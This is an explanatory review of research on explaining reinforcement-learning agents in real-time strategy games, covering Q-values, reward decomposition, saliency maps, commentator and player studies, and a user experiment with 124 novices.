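# Explaining real-time strategy agents to users when an explanation has many features

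## How a game-playing agent chooses, and what there is to explain

Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of how to make the choices of trained software agents understandable to people. A program can print every number behind one of its choices, but in a strategy game there can be more than a hundred thousand of them, too many for anyone to read.

### States, actions and Q-values

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent, a program that acts in some environment, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, called the *state*, and picks one of the available *actions*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The goal of training is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole run, so a good action may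 bring no immediate reward but lead to a large one later.

Most methods give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. The *Q-value* of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

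Suppose an agent can attack now and receive a reward of 2, with nothing afterwards, or save its money and receive a reward of 4 two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, attacking has a Q-value of 2 and saving has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 4 = 3.24, so the agent saves. If saving led to the reward of 4 only half the time, its Q-value would drop to 1.62 and the agent would attack. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value follows a *greedy* policy. When researchers write that an agent "prefers" one action to another, they mean only that the first has the higher Q-value.

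The agent learns these values from experience. In Q-learning, a standard method described in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), the program computes a target after every step by adding the reward it just received to the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It then moves its old estimate a fraction of the way toward that target. Suppose the estimate for saving is 3.0. Saving brings no immediate reward, and the best action in the next state has a value of 3.6, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the target is 0 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the gap, to 3.024. A complex game has far too many states to store these estimates in a table, so a neural network computes them instead, and people can't tell what the network's weights mean by looking at them.

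The network's Q-values are at least readable, but they carry little information. They show that saving scores 1.24 higher than attacking, but not why. An action with an immediate reward of 3.24 would get the same Q-value as one with a reward of 4 two steps later, although the two futures are quite different. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) start from this gap in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*. A person defending a choice would probably compare the likely results of each option, which a pair of Q-values leaves out.

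### Why strategy games make it harder

In a real-time strategy (RTS) game, players gather resources, build forces and fight without taking turns. The best-known research example is StarCraft II. DeepMind (2019), which built the StarCraft agent AlphaStar, noted that a game can last up to an hour and that an early action may not bring a benefit for a long time. An explanation of an opening move therefore has to refer to events many minutes later, which the agent can only estimate.

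The number of possible actions is a separate difficulty. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a single AlphaStar action as a combination of choices: one of several hundred action types, any subset of the agent's units to carry it out, a target, and when to observe and act next. Fifty units alone can form about 10¹⁵ different subsets, and all the choices together give roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. The total depends on how AlphaStar encodes actions, but any reasonable encoding would give an enormous number.

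A user who asks "why did it do that?" usually wants to know why the agent did that rather than something else, and in a real-time strategy game the alternative could be almost anything. The game also has no turns to mark where one decision ends and the next begins. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) points out that people who watch the same StarCraft play notice different decisions, which makes a controlled comparison of explanations difficult.

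Most users also cannot rely on their own judgement of the move. DeepMind (2019) reported that by October 2019 AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official game server. If an agent plays much better than the user, a move that surprises the user is weak evidence that the agent made a mistake.

### Tug of War

Researchers at Oregon State University built Tug of War, a smaller game that runs on StarCraft II and has only some of these difficulties. Lin's group used it, as did Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*. The map has a top lane and a bottom lane, and each player has a base at their end of each lane. The first player to destroy either enemy base wins.

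The game runs in 30-second waves. Before each wave the players receive a small amount of money, and each picks one lane and decides how many production buildings to buy there. Every building then produces one unit at the start of each wave. Players don't control the units, which march down their lane, fight the enemies they meet and attack the enemy base if they get close enough. Of the three unit types, Marines beat Immortals, Immortals beat Banelings and Banelings beat Marines. A player can also save for up to three pylons, expensive buildings that raise the income from later waves. Saving for one means buying fewer units in the meantime, and the opponent may attack before the investment pays off. If all four bases survive 40 waves, the owner of the base with the lowest health loses.

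An agent in this game acts only at *decision points*, the last moment before each wave, so a game contains at most 40 decisions. At each decision point, the agent receives a numerical snapshot with the wave number, the health of the bases, its own money, both sides' buildings and the number of troops in each of four stretches of each lane. Only the opponent's unspent money is hidden, and an observer could work it out from the purchases so far. The outcome of a decision is still uncertain, because the damage in fights varies a little and the agent cannot know what the opponent will buy next.

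The number of possible purchases depends on how much money the agent has. Lin and colleagues give a range from tens to thousands, while Lam and colleagues put the top of the range at tens of thousands. A simplified calculation shows how fast the number grows. If all three types of production building cost the same (in the real game they do not) and we ignore pylons, a player who can afford three buildings has 39 possible purchases across the two lanes. With money for ten buildings the number is 571, and with money for thirty it is 10,911. An agent that saves for a few waves therefore has many more alternatives than one that spends as it goes.

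The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and it arrives only when the game ends. Lin and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.9999, so a win at the fortieth decision still counts for 0.996 at the first. With the earlier example's factor of 0.9, it would count for about 0.016, and the agent would have almost no reward to aim for in its opening moves. Because the discount factor is so close to 1, a Q-value in Tug of War can be read as roughly the agent's estimate of its chance of winning. That single number does not show which base is in danger or which units are supposed to save it.

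The game suits explanation research mainly because an experimenter can pause it at any decision and ask several people about the same choice. Each decision happens at a definite moment, with a definite list of alternatives and a state that fits on a screen.

### What an explanation can show, and what it is for

Saulières sorts the research by whether a method sets out to explain the agent's whole policy, one sequence of play, or one action in one state. The survey counts 176 works on policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences.

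One way to explain a single action is to show which inputs mattered. A saliency map does this by colouring the parts of the state where a change would most affect the network's output. People often describe these as the parts where the agent is "looking", but the colours show only how sensitive the output is to each part. Lin and colleagues object that such maps lack a clear semantics and leave much to the viewer's interpretation. For example, a viewer who sees a bright patch over an enemy tank cannot tell from it whether the tank counted for or against the chosen move.

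Predicted outcomes are the agent's estimates of what will follow from an action, such as how much damage Immortals will do to the top base. Comparing the predictions for two actions gives a *contrastive explanation*, an account of why the agent prefers one action to a named alternative. Someone still has to choose that alternative, which takes work because there are thousands of candidates.

Reasoning steps are available only for some agents. Many RL agents are reactive, meaning that a network turns the state into Q-values with no intermediate steps a person could follow. Lam and colleagues worked with a planning agent, which builds a tree of its own possible moves and the opponent's replies before it chooses. A person can check one branch of that tree against the rules of the game and common sense, even if no one could understand the whole tree.

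What users should see depends on their goal. Some want to predict what the agent will do. A *mental model* is psychologists' term for the internal picture that lets a person understand and anticipate how something behaves, and Anderson and colleagues treat successful prediction as a sign of a very good one. A developer may care more about finding faults, and could be satisfied with spotting one plainly wrong prediction deep in the tree, whether or not the rest makes sense. Other users need to decide when to rely on the agent and when to overrule it.

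These aims can conflict. An explanation that looks sensible raises a user's confidence, which is good if the agent is right but harmful if it is wrong. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by measuring only satisfaction or trust.

### Sound, complete and short enough to read

The Oregon State researchers took their design rules from earlier work on ordinary machine-learning systems. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built a program that sorted messages into topic folders, showed its reasons, and let users correct those reasons directly. The approach raised participants' understanding of the system by 52%, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people who used a conventional version. Anderson and colleagues carried four of the principles over to RL agents:

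- *Be iterative.* People build a mental model over many small interactions, so an explanation should support repeated visits.
- *Be sound.* Everything in the explanation should be true of the system's actual computation.
- *Be complete.* The explanation should leave out nothing that entered the decision.
- *Do not overwhelm.* The user has to be able to take it in.

A sound explanation matches the agent's computation, even when that computation is mistaken. If an agent leaves its bottom lane undefended because its network wrongly predicts that the base will survive, a sound explanation shows that wrong prediction, which a person looking for faults needs to see.

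The last two principles are compatible enough when there are only a handful of features. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with paper explanations that varied in soundness and completeness. The group with the soundest and most complete explanations took three of the top four scores for understanding, and most of the group with a middling version ended up near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overload people and the middling version to work best. People given sound but incomplete explanations also did badly. The three people who trusted their explanations least were all in the group with the least sound ones, which reduced each recommendation to a single feature.

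That is a useful warning against assuming that shorter is better. But each group had only four or five people, and each song's sheet listed only seven musical features. Even with so few features, the researchers saw a risk that people would focus on one complicated explanation and neglect the others.

One of the Tug of War strategy agents predicts 131 features for every action, so a complete report of its predictions for a decision with 1,000 possible purchases contains 131,000 numbers. Over 40 such decisions, the total exceeds five million. Comparing just two actions reduces the report to 262 numbers, but that is still a lot to read and leaves out the other 998 actions.

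Here, a more complete explanation is harder to read, and the obvious ways to shorten it each have a drawback. A designer can explain a simpler model than the one the agent really uses, which makes the explanation less sound. The designer can instead drop features, which makes it less complete. Kulesza and colleagues give the example of a model with 10,000 features whose explanation includes only the ten most telling ones for each prediction. Leaving the explanation at full length is also a problem, since Anderson and colleagues found that novices struggled with too much information in a game far simpler than Tug of War.

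The principle of iteration suggests getting round this by keeping all the information available but presenting it in steps. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) offers some support. In its experiment, 32 people judged a real-estate recommender after reading either a summary or a detailed account of its training data, all at once or in stages. Those who got the detail in stages wrote the best critiques and reported about as much mental load as those who read summaries. The same detail delivered all at once was not reliably better than a summary. Participants found the summaries more comfortable, though, so a designer who asked users what they liked would have picked the weaker version. The groups were small, and a property recommender is very different from a strategy game, where the user must also decide which of thousands of actions to examine. Still, much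 of the overload seems to come from how the information is presented rather than how much of it there is.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

We can only learn whether any of this works for RL agents by testing it with users, and most papers on explainable RL don't include such a test. Saulières's survey, which covers work up to 2024, includes 238 papers that deal directly with explainable RL, and 55 of them (about 23%) included a user study. The number of papers that compared their method with another explanation method was also 55, by coincidence.

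Researchers can evaluate an explanation without recruiting participants by measuring how closely it matches the agent's computation, how stable it is or how long it takes to produce. These measures can establish that an explanation is sound, but not that reading it helps people predict the agent better. Saulières argues that every method should be tested in at least one user study.

The survey also calls for dedicated user interfaces and considers a good interface at least as important as a good explanation method. Lin and colleagues had reached a similar view from the engineering side, though they left user studies of their own agent to future work. They wrote that when there are many features, users should be able to explore the predictions and attributions for different actions "flexibly and on demand".

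## What commentators and spectators look for in StarCraft matches

A designer who lets users explore an explanation on demand has to guess what they will look for, because that should be easiest to find. Researchers at Oregon State University first studied people who already try to understand StarCraft players without explanation software. *How the Experts Do It*, by Dodge, Penney and colleagues, analyses professional commentary. For *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), Penney, Dodge and colleagues watched experienced players assess what they believed was an AI. *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2021) compares the two groups and adds a third study, of experts trying to understand AlphaStar.

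### Sorting questions by type

The researchers counted what people wanted to know using categories that Brian Lim and Anind Dey had published in 2009. Lim and Dey worked on context-aware applications, which are programs that act on information about the user's situation. They called their categories *intelligibility types*, and each one is a kind of question a user might have about a system. Suppose a program flashes a light to remind someone of an anniversary. The user might ask what the program is doing or what information it has, such as today's date (a "what" question), why it flashed the light (a "why" question), or why it didn't book a restaurant (a "why not" question).

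About 19% of Lim and Dey's 250 participants asked for a "why" explanation, making it the most requested type. *Wait, But Why?*, by Robertson, Kokkinakis and colleagues, describes a related experiment in which people who received why explanations predicted a system's output better than people who received other kinds or none.

For StarCraft, the researchers added a category for judgements of how good a move was. They also broadened "what" to cover anything about the state of the game, so asking for a unit's name counts as a "what" question. This broad definition probably explains part of the difference between their results and Lim and Dey's.

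### Information foraging theory

The researchers also studied how people find their answers, using information foraging theory, which grew out of models of animals hunting for food. The person searching is the *predator* and the information they want is the *prey*. Information is found in *patches*, such as one area of the map or a tab that lists each player's units. *Cues* are signs that point to a patch, such as a cluster of moving dots on the small overview map, which may mean an attack is coming. *Scent* is the searcher's guess, based on the cues, about what the patch contains.

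According to the theory, people compare the value they expect from staying where they are with the value they expect elsewhere, each relative to the cost of getting it. For example, a viewer watching a quiet base might expect ten more seconds there to yield 2 points of useful information, and two seconds spent opening a list of units under construction to yield 1 point. The list offers 0.5 points a second and the base only 0.2, so the viewer opens the list. Real viewers estimate value and cost only roughly, and their estimates are often wrong.

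Earlier research had applied the theory to websites and programming tools. A programmer tracking down a bug usually has a few links to choose from, but each may lead through a long chain of files. Penney and colleagues found the opposite in StarCraft, where most answers are only a few clicks away but there are a great many places to click, and professional players change the game with several hundred actions a minute. The researchers call this the "many paths" problem.

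### How commentators explain a match

StarCraft commentators, known as shoutcasters, work in pairs and explain a live match to an audience that can't ask them questions. Dodge and colleagues randomly picked one game from each of ten matches at top-tier tournaments in 2016 and 2017, which featured sixteen commentators in total. After discarding jokes and other filler, they sorted the remaining 1,024 explanations by the question each one implicitly answered. Two researchers coded 34% of the explanations independently, reached 80% agreement, and then divided the rest between them.

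The commentators answered "what" questions 595 times and "why" questions only 27 times. Penney and colleagues attribute this largely to the effort "why" answers take. A "why" answer has to connect two moments. One pair explained that a player would build air defences after seeing the enemy's flying units, which meant recalling an earlier sighting and predicting a purchase. The match also continues while commentators explain, and they often broke off because something new had happened.

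Commentators could convey a player's purpose with less effort by describing the present and adding what might come next. One pair remarked that marines were killing a player's workers and that the player needed units there. They didn't say the reinforcements would be for protecting the workers, but a knowledgeable listener could work it out.

The commentators usually gave exact figures for workers, which the display counts for them. But about half of their mentions of cheap fighting units had no precise number, as in "a lot of marines."

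The commentators kept a list of everything under construction on screen almost all the time. They often opened the list of units when a fight was about to start, and sometimes checked the losses afterwards. They switched to a single player's view of the map 36 times, usually to judge how much that player's scouts had discovered. They still missed things. One pair had the camera on a fight at one base while a second fight destroyed another base, and they noticed only later.

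### What players asked about a supposed AI

For the second study, the researchers recruited 20 Oregon State undergraduates with at least ten hours of StarCraft experience, excluding computer science students. On average, participants had played 93 hours casually and 47 competitively. They worked in pairs, so that they would talk, and watched a 16-minute replay that they could pause, rewind and search. Both players in the replay were human professionals, but the researchers labelled one "CPU1" and told participants it was an unfinished AI with some flaws. The participants believed this. Each pair wrote down the events they considered critical to the outcome, and the researchers then interviewed them about where they had looked and why.

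The table compares the questions that participants asked aloud with the questions that commentators answered. One explanation could answer more than one question, so the commentators' 1,024 explanations gave 1,349 answers.

| Type | What it covers | Asked by players | Answered by commentators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Anything about the state of the game | 148 (73%) | 595 (44%) |
| What could happen | Possible or future events | 16 (8%) | 376 (28%) |
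| How to | Rules, tips and general strategy | 9 (4%) | 233 (17%) |
| Judgement | How good a move was | 8 (4%) | 112 (8%) |
| Why did | Reasons for an action | 14 (7%) | 27 (2%) |
| Why didn't | Reasons for not acting | 7 (3%) | 6 (<1%) |

The percentages don't seem to reflect just a couple of unusual conversations, even though two talkative pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions and two other pairs asked one each. Without the two talkative pairs, 45 of the remaining 62 questions are "what" questions, again 73%, and only five are "why" questions.

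Many of the "what" questions were basic. About 43% asked what some object or action was, 18% asked how many there were, and 17% asked about something earlier in the game. "Why" questions tended to follow surprises. One participant saw a large group of units sitting in a corner and asked why the player hadn't sent them to fight. Half of the pairs never asked a "why" question, and some of them remarked that the supposed AI was playing a standard game.

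Applying these results to real agents is risky, because an agent that plays less conventionally would presumably prompt more "why" questions. The participants could also ask only each other, and a partner who knew nothing about how the AI worked could hardly explain its reasons. Some implied a "why" question in a statement, such as a remark that it was interesting the AI hadn't taken a nearby resource, but the coding counted only questions.

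### Are reasons unwanted, or just hard to absorb?

At least three things could explain why the commentators didn't give reasons. Their audience may not need reasons, may be unable to take them in during a live match, or may want reasons that are too hard for commentators to produce on the spot. Robertson and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities using Dota 2, a team-based game related to real-time strategy games.

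In one study, 111 Dota 2 players watched the first ten minutes of a professional match with its normal commentary. One group saw only the broadcast. The other two also had a map on which icons appeared for 12 events, and clicking an icon opened a short text. For one of these groups, the text described what had happened, in about 22 words. For the other, it explained why it had happened, in about 75 words written by expert players. Everyone then rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale and answered seven multiple-choice questions about the match.

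| Group | Correct answers (of 7) | Mental effort (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast only | 3.78 | 5.10 |
| With "what" texts | 5.03 | 5.65 |
| With "why" texts | 4.64 | 6.20 |

Compared with the broadcast-only group, the "what" group remembered significantly more and the "why" group reported significantly more effort. Robertson and colleagues conclude that "why" explanations are too demanding for a live audience. That goes further than the data, since the two groups with texts did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. The "why" texts were also more than three times as long as the "what" texts, which the researchers acknowledge probably added to the effort. The quiz contained only "what" questions, such as which player landed the first attack, so it could not measure what viewers had learned about the teams' reasons. The experiment is good evidence that short notes help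 people follow a match, but it doesn't show whether "why" explanations improve their understanding of the players.

Commentators are also limited by not knowing the players' reasons. *Explaining how to play real-time strategy games* (Metoyer, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) studied players who explained their own moves. Five experienced players each played two games of Wargus, a medieval strategy game, and explained what they were doing to a novice who sat beside them and asked questions. The researchers split the conversation into short units and coded each one by content and type of statement.

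Even these players rarely stated their goals. Facts about the game or the current situation made up 34.6% of the units, instructions 12.1%, constraints such as "building archers requires wood" 11.7%, and goals only 7.9%. This surprised the researchers because the same players summed up their strategies clearly in a questionnaire after the session. Novices asked questions especially often after a direct instruction. Facts followed 44.9% of all questions, and goals followed 1.9%.

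With only five pairs and one simple map, the exact percentages don't mean much, but the pattern suggests that people often give a reason by stating the relevant fact. For example, "Farms supply food" answers a novice who wonders why you want a farm, although it doesn't state a purpose. If so, counting explicit "why" statements would underestimate how much reasoning people convey.

### What the players missed

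Looking around a StarCraft match took the undergraduates a lot of time and attention. One pair clicked through seven places on the map to find out whether a player was building anything new, which a menu would have shown them in two clicks. Pairs took an average of 34 minutes to go through the 16-minute replay. The slowest pair took 61 minutes and rewound repeatedly, but one member still complained of being unable to keep track of everything. Three pairs barely rewound and let many events pass.

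As a result, they missed events that they considered important. A new base brings in extra resources, and eight of the ten pairs listed at least one new base as a critical event. The players in the replay built eight new bases, but only one pair recorded all eight. Penney and colleagues traced nine of the omissions to a distraction, which in eight cases was units fighting or about to fight.

Participants also noted very few scouting moves once fighting began at about the five-minute mark, although they said scouting mattered and had noted several moves earlier. The commentators on the same match made most of their remarks about scouting after that point.

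The number of objects on the map can't fully explain why viewers miss events, because some pairs missed a new base 90 seconds into the game, when there were only 13 objects. Fights are also more exciting to watch than a new building. Viewers can't ask about an event they never noticed, so an interface that only answers questions will leave some important decisions unexplained.

### Experts puzzled by a real agent

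Penney and colleagues used AlphaStar's matches to study what happens when the player really is an AI. AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, each by five games to nil. The researchers examined the live commentary, a later analysis by the commentator Artosis, and MaNa's own review of his games.

StarCraft players generally agree that 16 workers are enough to mine the minerals at one base, and the game's display shows 16 as the target. AlphaStar often had more than 20. The live commentators first treated the extra workers as waste, but became less sure as AlphaStar kept winning. Artosis later compared incomes and found AlphaStar's was higher. He suggested that spare workers might cushion the losses from a raid, or that AlphaStar might be preparing to move them to its next base. Both ideas make sense, but a replay can't show whether either influenced the agent's choice. MaNa had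 21 workers on minerals in a later exhibition match, and the commentators wondered if he had picked up the habit from AlphaStar.

In another game, AlphaStar built a pylon, a cheap support building, inside MaNa's base. Artosis first called it about as worthless as anything could be, but roughly eight minutes into his analysis he decided it was a worthwhile sacrifice because it had bought time for an attack. MaNa gave the pylon no credit and blamed his own mistakes for the loss.

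Penney and colleagues separate two questions: why *anyone* would make such a move, and why *this agent* made it. An expert can often answer the first from knowledge of the game, but risks mistaking that answer for an answer to the second. Artosis warned against this, saying "you don't want to just rationalize everything".

### What a designer can take from this

These findings suggest that facts about the current state and what the agent is doing should be very easy to find. Commentators knew to keep the construction list open, but most of the undergraduates didn't, so the interface should probably display it by default. It should also draw attention to important events that are dull to look at. Penney and colleagues also suggest a to-do list, so that a user who breaks off to watch a battle can return to an earlier question. The researchers did not build or test these proposals in these studies.

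The case for keeping reasons short depends on time pressure. Robertson and colleagues themselves suggest saving longer "why" explanations for lulls in the action. The pauses in Tug of War give a user time to read a longer explanation, but the many-paths problem remains because there are just as many purchases to ask about.

Penney and colleagues propose commentators as a possible "gold standard" for the content of explanations. This is reasonable for describing a match, but commentators are a poor standard for explaining an agent's reasons, because they explain human players and cannot see inside them. Dodge and colleagues note that their findings therefore apply best to explanation methods that ignore a system's internals. A program trained to imitate Artosis could give a fluent account of the extra workers without consulting the agent's Q-values. That account might be right, but it would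 not be sound, because it would not be based on how the agent made its decision.

Designers also can't learn from these studies how many predicted outcomes to show. The participants saw no Q-values or predictions, so they could hardly have asked about them. They also knew StarCraft well, whereas a newcomer might need help with the game before any explanation of the agent made sense.

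## Saliency maps and reward bars tested on 124 novices

In the StarCraft studies, people had to infer a player's reasons from its moves. In autumn 2018 the Oregon State group ran an experiment in which people could also see some of the values the agent computed. Anderson and colleagues built a small strategy game, trained an agent to play it, and gave each of 124 students one of four interfaces, with saliency maps, bars for predicted rewards, both, or neither. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the experiment at greater length. The agent was very small even for its time, with four possible actions and a few small neural networks, so it was possible to show people nearly everything it computed.

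### Splitting a Q-value into reward bars

The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. At each decision point it must attack one of the objects around it, which may be enemy forts and tanks or friendly forts, towns and cities. It gains points when enemies lose health or die, and loses points when it or friendly objects do. After destroying something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. The run ends when it dies. Large forts have more health than small ones and hit harder, so attacking a large fort may earn more points but end the run sooner.

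An ordinary Q-value would mix all these gains and losses into one number. *Reward decomposition* keeps them apart. The designer sorts the rewards into types, and at every step the agent receives a separate reward for each type. It then learns a separate Q-value for each one. Q_c(s, a) is the discounted reward of type c to expect if the agent takes action a in state s, and the overall Q-value is the sum:

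Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

This agent had six types, for damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. A separate network estimated the Q-value for each type. After every step in training, the program updated all six with the same rule:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [R_c(s, a) + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

Here R_c is the reward of type c that the agent just received, α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent takes there. The method is called SARSA. Unlike Q-learning, it computes the target from the action the agent will actually take next, which is sometimes random because the agent is still exploring.

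All six updates have to use the same next action. If each used the action that was best for its own type of reward, the values for enemy forts and friendly forts would be based on different futures, and their sum would not match any game that could be played. With a shared next action, the six updates add up to exactly the ordinary SARSA update for the total.

Earlier researchers had used decomposition to speed up learning. In 2018, Erwig and colleagues proposed also using it to explain an agent's choices, with one bar for each type of reward. The table uses invented numbers to show how a person would compare two actions.

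| Reward type | Attack large fort | Attack small fort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort damaged | 60 | 35 | +25 |
| Enemy fort destroyed | 90 | 110 | −20 |
| Friendly fort damaged | −20 | −30 | +10 |
| Friendly fort destroyed | −15 | −25 | +10 |
| Town or city damaged | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Town or city destroyed | −10 | −12 | +2 |
| **Total** | **100** | **73** | **+27** |

The totals show only that the agent prefers the large fort by 27 points. The bars also show that the small fort is the better target for destruction points, while the large one is better for damage and has smaller expected losses to friendly forts. The difference in expected losses is odd, because neither action attacks a friendly fort. A person who noticed it might wonder what the agent is predicting.

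The bars are sound in the sense used earlier, because the agent chooses by adding up these six numbers. But they lack detail. For example, a bar for damage to friendly forts doesn't show which fort the agent will hit, or when.

### How the saliency maps work

One way to make a saliency map is to disturb part of the agent's input and measure how much the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) does this by blurring a small patch of the screen. For example, blurring a patch that contains the ball in Pong spreads out the ball's pixels and gives the network less precise information about where the ball is. The score for the patch is half the squared difference between the network's outputs for the original and the blurred picture. The program repeats this for patches all over the screen and colours each one by its score.

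The maps helped students in a test where the researchers knew the right answer. The researchers trained two kinds of agent to imitate an expert player and added a row of dots to the top of the screen. The dots showed the expert's next move for one kind of agent and were random for the other. After training, the two kinds looked much the same when they played. The researchers showed 31 students videos of both playing Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without maps, 11 students correctly picked the agent trained with random dots, which hadn't learned to rely on them. With maps, 18 did. Everyone watched the videos without maps first, so a second viewing may have helped a little, but students who switched generally cited the dots as their reason.

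Anderson and colleagues adapted the method so that it changed whole objects instead of patches of pixels. They used five kinds of change, each with its own map:

- raising or lowering an object's health by 30%;
- removing a tank;
- turning a large object into a small one, or the reverse;
- turning a city into a fort, or the reverse;
- turning a friend into an enemy, or the reverse.

For each object, the program made the change, recomputed one of the agent's Q-values, and recorded the size of the difference. For example, if the predicted reward for damaging enemy forts is 60 and falls to 5 when one fort becomes friendly, the friend/enemy map gets a value of 55 at that fort's position. The program scaled the values by the largest it had found across 16,855 games and coloured them from black (low) to white (high).

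The map records the size of the change but not its direction. The tutorial nevertheless described the maps to participants as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall".

With four actions and six types of reward, each decision had 24 bars. Each bar had five maps of its own, so a choice among four targets came with 120 maps.

### Four groups and fourteen decisions

The participants were students at Oregon State University. The researchers excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, so these people were novices in AI, but most were not novices in games. Of the 124, 97 had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. Sessions had between one and six people, and the researchers randomly assigned each session to one of four groups of about 31:

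- *Control* saw the map, the score and the agent's moves.
- *Saliency* also saw saliency maps for the action the agent chose.
- *Rewards* saw the reward bars for all four actions, but no maps.
- *Everything* saw both the bars and the maps.

After a 20-minute tutorial, participants worked through the same 14 decision points. At each one, they first saw only the game map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and wrote down why. Then they saw the agent's actual move and any explanation their group received, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. They had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each later one.

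At the end, participants described the agent's method in their own words, and the researchers scored the answers as a measure of each person's mental model. Four basic ideas were worth 25 points each: the agent acts consistently, it tries to maximise its score, it attacks enemies rather than friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. Participants earned a few extra points for subtler observations, such as that the agent considers future rewards, and lost points for mistakes, such as claiming that it tries to preserve its own tank. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the answers and agreed on 90% of the codes. Changing the size of the bonuses and penalties made little difference to the comparison between groups.

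### What people understood about the agent

The everything group gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = .005). The variance figures in the 2020 article imply a gap of about 23 points, on a scale where the four basic ideas add up to 100. Scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 31, so many people who saw no explanation did better than people who saw all of it.

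Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both saliency maps and reward bars to do significantly better than the control group. This doesn't show that both together are better than bars alone, which would require comparing those two groups directly. When the researchers pooled the groups, the two that saw bars did significantly better than the two that didn't (p = .012). The same comparison for saliency maps fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .086), so the bars may well account for most of the improvement.

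Some of that advantage may also come from the scoring. A quarter of the basic marks went to people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, and 36 of the 46 who mentioned this had seen reward bars. But the tutorial had told them that the bars showed the AI's prediction of its future score, so they could have earned those marks by repeating that description.

The most interesting observation, which can't have come from a label, was that in many cases the bars for friendly damage were strongly negative even when the agent was choosing between enemies. During training, SARSA learns the value of what the agent actually does, including its random exploratory moves. Some of those moves were attacks on friends, so the agent learned to predict heavy losses from hitting its own side. After training it stopped exploring and attacked a friend only when it had no other option, but its predictions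 stayed the same.

Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia" and treat it as a bug in the agent's estimates. All eight participants who described it had seen reward bars. Only half of the participants in the study saw bars, so all eight would come from that half by chance about once in 256 times. The participant with the highest score also worked out that the agent preferred large forts that would kill it sooner, because low health might leave it with only friends it could safely attack.

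This is a good example of a sound explanation exposing a wrong prediction, but the success rate was fairly low. More than 50 other people looked at the same bars for up to two hours and didn't report the problem.

Saliency maps also seemed to help people notice that the agent became reckless when it was close to death, since it had little left to lose. Of the fifteen participants who wrote about this, ten had seen maps. Chance alone would give seven or eight, so this is weak evidence.

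In the 2020 article's control group, participants with gaming experience tended to describe the agent better than those without it (a correlation of 0.44), but in the two groups with reward bars the relationship disappeared or slightly reversed. Perhaps the bars gave participants information that experienced players could otherwise work out. Only about four people in the everything group lacked gaming experience, though, so this needs a larger test.

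On a standard workload questionnaire, people who saw the reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps.

### Describing the agent was easier than predicting it

The groups' accuracy in predicting moves varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. At four of the 14 decision points, at least three quarters of the control group predicted the move correctly, which left little room for an explanation to help. At others, no group did better than random guessing.

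In one of the hard decisions, the agent chose among three similar enemy forts and attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest. Everyone in the rewards group got it wrong. A few people in the everything group got it right by combining the bars with the health map, which suggested that the agent's own health mattered, but the group as a whole did no better than guessing.

The bars were more useful when an enemy tank was threatening a friendly city. Many participants expected the agent to protect the city, as a human player might, but it ignored enemy tanks unless they were the only enemies on the map. It may have ignored them because none of its six reward types covers damage to an enemy tank. At all three decision points with an enemy tank, the two groups with bars predicted best.

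Reward bars also changed how people reasoned. Participants in the rewards group often predicted a move by imagining what the bars would look like, about 3.5 times each over the 14 decisions, compared with once for the saliency group. They also mentioned the current state of the game less often than any other group, in an average of 9.1 decisions, compared with 11.6 for the control group. So the bars may have drawn some attention away from the map, which also contained useful clues. The researchers suspect that the distance between the bars and the map on the screen made this worse.

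Anderson and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether reward bars helped people predict the agent's behaviour. They also write that a very good mental model lets a person make such predictions. If so, the better written descriptions in the earlier result are only partial evidence of a very good mental model.

### Was it too much information?

At three decision points, the everything group made the worst predictions of the four groups and the control group made the best. At the first, a control participant correctly expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant in the everything group tried to consider the agent's own health, then which objects were friends, then which enemies had more health, and picked the wrong target.

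The researchers interpret this as overload, and the written answers support this interpretation. The ranking alone is less convincing, because if the order of the four groups were random at every decision, this pattern would still appear at three or more of the 14 decisions about one time in ten.

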